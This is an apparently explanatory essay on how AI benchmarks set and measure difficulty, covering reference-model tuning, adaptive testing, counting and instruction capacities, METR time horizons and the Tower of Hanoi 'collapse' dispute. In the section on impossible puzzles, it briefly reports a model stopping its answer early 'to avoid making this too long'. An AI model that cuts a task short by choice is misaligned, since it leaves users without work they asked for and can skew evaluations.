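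The researchers then built LiveCodeBench-Plus, which combines 64 evolved problems with 27 difficult originals. Eight models score between 27.5% and 62.6% on it. These scores are well below 100% partly because the researchers had removed every problem that the same eight models together solved more than 75% of the time. Before this filtering, the models averaged 87.0% on a group of hard originals and 45.7% on the problems evolved from them.

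### Searching for topics where models fail

Translation and general knowledge tasks have no obvious setting for difficulty, but a program can still search for material that models handle badly. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) started with broad subjects such as law and business and had a model split them repeatedly into about 3,200 narrow topics. To measure a topic's difficulty, their program finds a text about it on the web and has three systems translate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three translators, also grades the translations. Difficulty is 100 minus the grade.

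Testing 25 texts on every topic would take about 80,000 of these measurements. The researchers instead treated the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. At each step, the program either tries a new topic or draws another text from the topic that looks hardest so far. After 4,500 measurements, about 6% of the full number, the ten topics it had picked were almost as hard as the ten hardest overall.

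The hardest topic was the difference between "prison" and "jail", with a difficulty of 39.5. The hardest section across three established translation tests had a difficulty of 17.3, even though its texts were about five times as long. Several of the other hardest topics were also fine points of law. A person might have guessed that legal terms are hard to translate, but probably couldn't have guessed which ones.

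The search also shows that a program can raise measured difficulty without finding harder texts. Xu and colleagues guided the search with a different automatic grader, MetricX. Between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, difficulty according to MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1, while difficulty according to the original grader fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The program was increasingly finding texts whose translations MetricX scored poorly, whether or not the translations were bad. The researchers suggest averaging two unrelated graders, or stopping when difficulty stops rising according to a grader that isn't guiding the search.

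### Hard for whom?

Critics say that a reference model can distort a benchmark, just as a grader can. If the reference is unusually easy to distract, adding irrelevant remarks will be the quickest way to bring its accuracy down to 25%, and the Hard level will mostly test resistance to distraction. A model without that weakness may find Hard easy, and another model's different weakness may go untested. The reference model's own score also becomes meaningless. Gemini 3 Flash averages 52.3% on NOLLI because the team tuned the puzzles so that it would score about 50%.

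One objection to setting difficulty by measured performance is that it can distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used "adversary" models to filter out easier test items. With the strongest adversaries, every model's accuracy on two language tests fell to between 35% and 45%, so changing a few answers could change the ranking. The filtered tests could also be unfairly hard for models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary.

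NOLLI's kinship puzzle shows how a ranking can depend on levels tuned to one model.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (reference) | 77% | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 54% | 77% |

Claude Opus 4.8 does best on the level that is supposed to be hardest. It trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points on Easy and leads it by 18 on Hard, and both gaps are around three standard errors. Scores for both Gemini models and GPT-5.5 fall as the levels get harder, as intended, so the difficulty levels measured on the reference model apply to some other models but not all.

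BenchEvolver's results give a similar reason for caution. The problems in its harder group had to be too hard for a panel of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen-3.7-Max, which was not on the panel, ranked last of eight models on the original problems but second on the evolved ones. The selection may explain part of this change, since the panel's models had to do well on the originals and badly on the evolved versions. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not on the panel either, and its score fell the most, by 60.5 points, so being outside the panel doesn't guarantee an advantage.

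Defenders of the approach mostly reply that the difficulty levels carry over to other models. Dsouza and colleagues found similar trends when they tested their benchmarks on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and concluded that the tests measure basic abilities and don't exploit one model's weaknesses. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because three models of the same period may share weaknesses. Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the difficulty of their topics carries over. Out of about 3,200 topics, the ten hardest for one translation system ranked, on average, between 10th and 48th hardest for another.

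*BenchEvolver* left Claude models off its panel because they did slightly worse on the original problems, and the search might have drifted towards failures specific to Claude. The search could also have drifted towards failures specific to the GPT and Gemini models it kept. But six expert programmers, who didn't know which problems were new, rated the evolved ones 3.2 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 1.8 for the originals, and found them slightly clearer. Problems that were hard only because of some quirk of the panel would not have produced that result.

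Another remedy is to use more reference models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a raw failure rate depends too much on which models a tester chooses. They instead estimate difficulty with item response theory, using 12 models of widely varying ability for most benchmarks. This lets them find gaps in the difficulty range where a benchmark has no questions. In eight of the 25 benchmarks they studied, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the range, and a model could improve within such a gap without its score changing much.

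Sun and colleagues' program, BenchFill, fills gaps in benchmarks by having a model rewrite existing questions until one is close to the target difficulty. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, the new questions missed their targets by an average of 0.005. The true error is probably larger, because the program picks the closest of up to 128 candidates and the researchers report the same difficulty estimates it used to pick them.

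A larger panel reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but a single ability score per model cannot account for the results on NOLLI's ciphers. On the Medium levels tuned to DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Flash does far worse than DeepSeek in English and far better in Korean.

In *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), an AI model questions two others to find out what they can do, then writes a maths problem that counts only if exactly one of them solves it. Using two solvers keeps the problem from being too easy or too hard. With only one, the question writer could always succeed by asking something impossible, if the aim was failure, or something trivial, if the aim was success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five question writers, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions and did worst when both solvers were strong. Even a successful question may not separate the two solvers reliably, because each gets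 only one attempt. If each had a 50% chance of solving it, exactly one would succeed half the time.

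## The case for measuring where a model fails

A fourth response to saturation is to increase the number of objects or rules in a task until the model fails. The model's capacity is the largest number it can handle at a stated success rate. Hearing and memory tests work similarly. An audiologist plays quieter and quieter tones until the patient stops responding, then records the quietest one heard. Psychologists test short-term memory by lengthening a list until a person can no longer repeat it.

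Capacity is measured in units of the task, so it doesn't depend on a reference model and has no ceiling at 100%. A model that can follow 80 rules has twice the capacity of one that can follow 40.

### Why one setting is not enough

Suppose models A, B and C have capacities of 50, 100 and 200 objects, meaning that each succeeds half the time with that many objects. Suppose also that a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over a range equal to a tenth of its capacity, so B scores 80% with 95 objects and 20% with 105. The table shows the scores the models would get on a benchmark where every item had the same number of objects.

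| Objects per item | A (capacity 50) | B (capacity 100) | C (capacity 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 75 objects, B and C tie, although C can handle twice as many as B. At 150, A and B tie at zero. Adding more items at the same setting wouldn't help, because a setting separates two models only if it lies between their capacities or in the narrow range where one of them is starting to fail. A setting of 100 puts all three in order, but only because it happens to match B's capacity. C would still score 100% there if its capacity were 2,000.

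A sweep over many loads avoids this problem. If the tester gives each model one item at every load from 1 to 300, the models get about 17%, 33% and 67% right, which is each capacity divided by 300. A percentage can therefore contain the same information as a capacity if the items cover the whole range evenly. But the percentage also depends on the range, so extending the sweep to 600 would halve all three percentages without changing the capacities.

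### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, ran such a sweep on 205 models. The model is given a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and must give the exact count without tools. The program starts with one item and adds one at a time, up to a limit of 3,000. Dai and Fan chose identical items because each one adds to the total without showing what the total is. A model that writes down a running total can't easily find its place in the row again.

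The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model made a mistake and then got at least one longer row right. Dai and Fan instead describe each model's results with two success rates, one above 50% for rows up to a certain length and one below 50% for longer rows. They try every dividing point and keep the one that makes the whole set of results most probable.

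Suppose a model attempts rows of 1 to 20 items. It gets the first ten right except for row 4, and the last ten wrong except for row 17. A boundary after row 10 gives success rates of 90% and 10%, which make the results about 1,600 times as probable as a single rate of 50% would. Moving the boundary by one row in either direction makes the results about one-sixth as probable. The model's counting capacity is therefore 10, even though it made its first mistake at row 4. To avoid finding a boundary in random noise, Dai and Fan accept one only if two rates make the results more than n times as probable as one rate does, where n is the number of rows.

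The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had the highest capacity, 627, but still broke down far below the test's ceiling of 3,000. In 38 measurements, the model reached the output length limit, so these give only a minimum capacity. The other 256 usable measurements ended when the model lost count. Testing the commercial models cost about $200 in total.

Accuracy usually drops abruptly. It fell from above 80% to below 20% over a median of about a tenth of the model's capacity, as in the invented example. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, still scored 80% or more with 313 items but 20% or less by 345. The width of this range varied from 5% of capacity for GPT-5.4 to 43% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark with 200 items in every row would have given most models a score near zero and couldn't have distinguished a capacity of 300 from one of 600.

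Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reached only about 157. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median length of text the models could accept grew about 80-fold. Counting capacity correlates with some broader tests, but the drop between the two Opus models shows it can't serve as a measure of general ability.

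### What else moves the threshold

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Capacity rose in some models, such as Claude Opus 4 (from 580 to 627), and fell in others, such as Claude Sonnet 4 (from 382 to 290).

Reasoning did help when a model could write down something it could later match to the text. When models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. A capacity therefore applies to one kind of load, and a change that raises one capacity may leave another unchanged.

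Changing the symbol or the separator can also raise or lower a model's capacity severalfold, even though the task is still to count. The table shows six of the 16 models that Dai and Fan tested with 11 combinations.

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "汉" with commas | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 349 |
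| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 84 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are about level with the first combination, but Gemini counts eight times as far with the last.

Across all 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. The remaining 18% came from random noise and from combinations that suited some models better than others. The 77% figure is uncertain (95% interval 50% to 88%), and it is high partly because these models differ so much in capacity. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the combination for 30%. The test is therefore good at separating a model that counts to 50 from one that counts to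 300, but much worse at ranking models with similar capacities.

Random variation also limits close comparisons. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities between 290 and 394. Dai and Fan say that scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, and they don't interpret gaps of that size between models.

The boundary and the pattern of mistakes around it are still distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan tested eight model names that a reseller advertised as versions of Claude. All eight had capacities of 460 to 480 and made nearly the same mistakes, although the genuine models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that all the Claude names referred to a single Opus-class system.

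A breakdown also needs interpreting, because a model can fail for reasons other than losing count. Beyond Gemini 3.7 Flash's boundary, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests on rows of up to 479 items. It had evidently kept track of the units but dropped a hundred. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to fail at around 39 to 65 items because it wrote out its counting and hit a 128-token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it counted to at least 320.

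Once researchers know where a model starts to fail, they can examine its internals on both sides of that boundary. Dai and Fan did this with six open models. Beyond the boundary, they could still detect a weakened signal of the count in each model's early layers, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right answer.

### Counting rules instead of items

Counting has an obvious unit of load, but many practical tasks don't. A tester might want to know how many instructions a model can follow at once, but adding an instruction often makes the others harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier test of two older models. They followed a rule limiting lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when it was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when it was combined with five other style rules. All six rules restrict the same text, so the result doesn't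 show whether the models lost track of the rule or the combined task was harder.

Kutomanov's solution is to use rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. For example, one rule might change every "table" to "river" and another every "seven" to "cloud". The rules don't interfere with each other, understanding the text doesn't help, and a program can check every replacement. Each rule then serves as one unit of load.

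Each occurrence of a word to be replaced is a separate trial, so one request provides many trials. Kutomanov demonstrated the method on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly small OpenAI model, with 2,958 requests that contained 642,430 trials. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text contained as many words to replace as possible, it could handle only about 18 or 19. A capacity in rules therefore means little unless the tester also states the other conditions, such as how many of the words must be replaced.

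The success rate matters too, because errors compound over a long text. If a model gets each replacement right 95% of the time, fewer than 95% of its long texts will be free of mistakes.

The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model loses a percentage point of accuracy for every ten rules, while another stays near 100% until collapsing at about 200 rules. At a 95% success rate, the first model has a capacity of 50 and the second about 200. At 50%, the first has a capacity of 500 and the second still about 200. Real models show both patterns. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 test that asked models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. For a model that declines steadily, the full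 curve is more informative than any single capacity.

### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Dai and Fan could test every length because counting questions take few resources to run. When questions take more resources, the tester can search for the limit instead. If a model always succeeded below its capacity and always failed above it, repeatedly halving the range would find a capacity between 1 and 3,000 in 12 questions. Real models are less consistent, so the tester needs statistics to estimate the limit.

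Educational testers solved this problem with adaptive testing. The program starts with a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks the question whose answer would most improve that estimate, usually one the test-taker has about an even chance of answering correctly. It updates the estimate after each answer, so a right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The result is a kind of threshold, the difficulty at which the test-taker succeeds half the time.

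Hofmann and colleagues built Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive system for testing language models. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of existing benchmark questions from the answers of 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during training. To check whether a score was informative beyond its own benchmark, they used it to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability and measured the error. They also measured how much scores jumped between consecutive points in training. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

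| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random questions | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random questions | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptive questions did better than 500 random ones on both measures. Hofmann and colleagues report that on MMLU, adaptive selection did better than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many questions.

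Part of the benefit comes from the scoring. The table's results for random questions are scored by plain accuracy. With ten random questions, scoring by ability estimates instead cut the rank error from 20.0 to 14.1, and adaptive selection cut it further to 10.1. With 500 questions, adaptive selection barely changed the rank error but more than halved the fluctuation, from 10.9 to 4.9.

Adaptive selection also avoids most faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A 100-question MMLU test contained on average 0.75 mislabelled questions under random selection and 0.01 under adaptive selection. The program can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, reaching that precision took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been too large or too small at some points.

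Balkır and colleagues extended the method to tasks with graded scores, such as translation and summarisation. Their program compares several models at once and concentrates on those whose order is still uncertain. With 2% of the questions, it put about seven out of eight pairs of models in the right order, compared with about four out of five for the same number of random questions. Estimating the difficulties first requires many models' answers, so the researchers calculate that the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

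Adaptive testing can't find a model's limit if it lies beyond the hardest questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions no earlier model solved get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model would quickly reach these questions, and the testing program would then have no basis for choosing among them.

### Measuring load in hours of human work

Practical software tasks have no natural count of items or rules, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their difficulty by the time a person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon measures human working time, a model with a two-hour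 horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. The chance P that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t is then

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that k is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Such a decline is far more gradual than in counting, so a tester needs tasks from well below the horizon to well above it.

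Someone who relies on a model may care more about its 99% horizon, which in this example would be only about seven minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't report this figure because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Short tasks are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, which often involves other people and goals that a program can't score.

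The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with that time. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

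The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and uses rough estimates for some tasks that nobody completed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timed workers were consistently faster or slower than usual, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the exact length of task they can handle.

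### When the tasks run out first

A measured threshold can keep rising only as long as the tester can make tasks that the best model fails. The blicket agents still solved every ordinary task with five objects, so those tests showed only that their capacity was at least five. Kutomanov found that some instruction-following tests also never reached the point of failure. In one, GPT-4o still followed 85% of its instructions when given the maximum of ten. Even with 500 words, IFScale didn't reach the point where the strongest models collapse, so their capacity would have to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the data.

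A test can also start at too high a difficulty or score answers too strictly. Another test in Kutomanov's review used 10 to 160 rules and counted only answers that followed every rule. By 80 rules, almost no answers from any of the five models did, so the upper half of the range gave no further information.

A tester can extend the range of a counting task by changing one number. METR has to design each new task and either time people on it or estimate how long they would take. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models, but only briefly.

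Claude Opus 4.6 appeared soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task collection was nearly saturated. It had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. Cotra wrote that it had become very hard to tell levels of ability apart in this range. The time horizon had no formal maximum, but the tasks could no longer measure it precisely.

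METR therefore had to find harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research and development were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and horizons on the original tasks double every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours within a year, or more than two 40-hour working weeks. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months.

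The update also includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks leave models room to improve, but a program can't check whether a model has succeeded. To find a threshold, METR would have to define a useful evaluation and have people judge every attempt.

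## Does a larger instance test the same ability?

Suppose a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and fails with ten. The larger puzzle may require an ability that the model lacks. Or the model may work the same way on both and have more chances to make a mistake on the longer one. Its answer may also not fit within the output limit, and in some other puzzles the larger version may have no solution. A tester who makes a task harder by enlarging it needs to tell these cases apart, because only the first shows weaker reasoning.

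### How small errors add up

If a model gets each of the 2^N − 1 moves in an N-disk puzzle right with probability p, and one wrong move spoils the answer, its chance of solving the puzzle is

p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
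| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of Tower of Hanoi moves right would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks but only 2% with twelve, although it is just as accurate on each move. On a chart of success against number of disks, this looks like a collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of moves required. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth would let the model handle only about three more disks at the same success rate.

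The formula assumes that every move is equally hard, that the model never corrects a mistake, and that errors are independent, so a mistake is no more likely in one attempt than in another. Real errors may cluster in certain attempts. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in nine attempts out of ten and gets 99% of moves right in the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99.9% per move, but it solves the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time instead of the 36% the formula predicts. Accuracy per move may also fall as puzzles grow, in which case the formula overestimates success. The formula is most useful as a baseline. If a model does much worse on large puzzles than its accuracy on small ones predicts, the added chances to make a mistake can't fully explain the drop.

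### Collapse on four puzzles

The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that leading models fail completely once puzzles pass a certain size. The team wanted to know when reasoning models do better than ordinary ones, so it compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a simulator checked every move.

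| Puzzle | Size parameter N | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: swap two rows of checkers by slides and jumps | Checkers of each colour | (N+1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across a river | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to N | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
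| Blocks World: restack blocks in a given order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues report that on small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though they were well below their output limit. The team interpreted this as evidence of a basic limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

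A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Hanoi results well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50, which implies an error on roughly 2% of moves. At that rate, a model would solve only about half of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its moves must have become less accurate as the puzzle grew.

Length alone also can't explain the differences between the puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that took 11. If all moves were equally hard, a model that gets 100 in a row right half the time would get 11 right 93% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They therefore use size to compare results within one puzzle and advise against using it across puzzles.

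### Impossible puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, replied the same month. Its strongest objection concerns River Crossing. The original experiment kept a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible to solve. Every answer to those puzzles scored zero, including any that correctly said there was no solution.

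Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles in a revised version. They argue that their finding still holds because models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Some answers broke the rules by the fourth move.

Lawsen also argued that the longest answers exceeded the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models' accuracy had collapsed at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens.

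An earlier version of the comment seemed to explain that too. It assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, so the total number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles, and Lawsen corrected the comment. The earlier version also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move but used 10 in its formulas.

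The corrected comment argues instead that models stop early by choice. It cites another user's test in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures and the shorter reasoning near the point of collapse, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves. A model that only cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, but the simulators found errors well before the end.

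Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle for 3 disks or 15, so the number of disks no longer affects the difficulty. The test shows that the models know the method, but not whether they can list all 32,767 moves without losing their place. A tester could reasonably want to measure either ability.

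Shojaee and colleagues tried the reverse by giving models the method in the prompt and asking them to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models failed because they couldn't carry out the steps reliably. The same test on Checker Jumping gives much weaker evidence, because the algorithm in the prompt only says to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

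The reply also tries to rule out slips by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next token. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But a model's first choice can still be a wrong move. Each size of the Hanoi puzzle also has only one starting position, so repeated attempts at temperature zero give essentially the same answer. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks with temperature zero but solved 44% of attempts at that size with normal sampling. The temperature-zero result probably reflects one unlucky answer more than a limit on the model's ability.

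### Why 100 pairs can be easier than five

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 10 trials per setting. To test the output-limit explanation, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. The output limit is therefore an unlikely cause, but slips could still explain the failures, since the model had to get all 255 moves right.

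When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The slip formula can't describe this kind of failure, because it doesn't come from any single wrong move.

Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. A two-seat boat can get up to three pairs across, a three-seat boat up to five, and a four-seat boat any number. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, which the models in Apple's study had failed at three pairs. It also reliably solved four-seat puzzles with 100 pairs. It did worst with three seats and four or five pairs.

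The number of crossings doesn't explain this.

| Pairs | Seats | Crossings in a good solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | Little trouble |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | Worst results |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | Reliable |

The solution to the puzzle with 100 pairs is long but repetitive. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, so nobody is ever separated from their agent, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. This pattern fails for five pairs and a three-seat boat, because two pairs don't fit. The solver has to split pairs up while keeping both banks safe, and few sequences of crossings do this.

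Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, a narrow zone between easy and impossible problems where solutions are scarce. Ten trials of one model can't locate such a zone precisely, but the contrast between 5 pairs and 100 is too large to be noise. The contrast also weakens Apple's reply, because the failure with three pairs reflected the models Apple tested, and a different model from the same year had little trouble with that kind of puzzle.

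### Path length and gates in mazes

In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026), Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues tried to separate length from other sources of difficulty. The model sees pictures of a maze and chooses one action at a time. Some mazes have doors that need a matching key, and others have gates that open when the model flips a switch elsewhere. The prompt doesn't explain what any object does. A search program computes the fewest actions needed from every position.

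Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes and solved only 6 of the 150 attempts between them. With so few successes, the researchers analysed progress instead:

progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end / actions needed at the start)

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and ends 30 actions away has made progress of 0.25. For each feature of the mazes, the researchers calculated R-squared, the share of the variation in progress that the feature and the choice of model together account for.

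| Feature | R-squared, all 150 attempts | R-squared, 69 attempts at mazes of 45 actions or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.171 | 0.012 |
| Number of gates | 0.122 | 0.255 |
| Number of switches | 0.104 | 0.247 |

Path length appears to be the main source of difficulty across the full set of mazes, but among the shorter ones it explains almost nothing and gates explain far more. Part of this reversal comes simply from removing the long mazes. The full set runs from 20 actions to more than 80, and path length can't explain much variation in difficulty once it hardly varies itself. Guruprasad and colleagues say that the ranking depends on the range of each feature. R-squared therefore describes a particular set of mazes and isn't a fixed measure of what makes mazes hard.

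The models' actions are better evidence that gates cause a separate problem. Opening a door and flipping a switch take about the same effort, but the models opened 15 doors and flipped only two switches. None of the 105 attempts at mazes with gates succeeded. In 38 of them, the agent stood on a working switch, where one more action would have opened the gate. These agents had walked far enough but had not worked out what the switch did. Adding a gate therefore tests something different from lengthening a corridor, although both lower the score.

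The low scores also depend on how the researchers presented the mazes. In a trial on 15 other mazes, the three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when the prompt included a written description of the current state, and in 5 of 45 without it. The main study left the description out, so some of the failures may come from misreading pictures. The conclusion about unfamiliar mechanisms is based on a single example, the switch.

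### Where different tasks break down

Srivastava and colleagues found that increasing the size of problems in BeyondBench had opposite effects on different tasks. Most open models did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. That drop is too steep to come from a constant error rate per move. At a constant rate, a model that solves 80% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 64% with six disks and 40% with seven. Performance fell in a similar way after 7 to 10 matrices on matrix chain problems, which ask for the order of multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations.

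Accuracy was 80% to 90% on 4-by-4 Sudoku and under 10% on 9-by-9 grids. Srivastava and colleagues call this a cliff too, but the grid grows from 16 cells to 81. Without results for sizes in between, nobody can tell whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually.

On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fell slowly, from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. On cryptarithmetic, where each letter in a sum stands for a digit, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words can make these puzzles easier because there are never more than ten digits to assign, and each extra column adds an equation that rules out wrong assignments.

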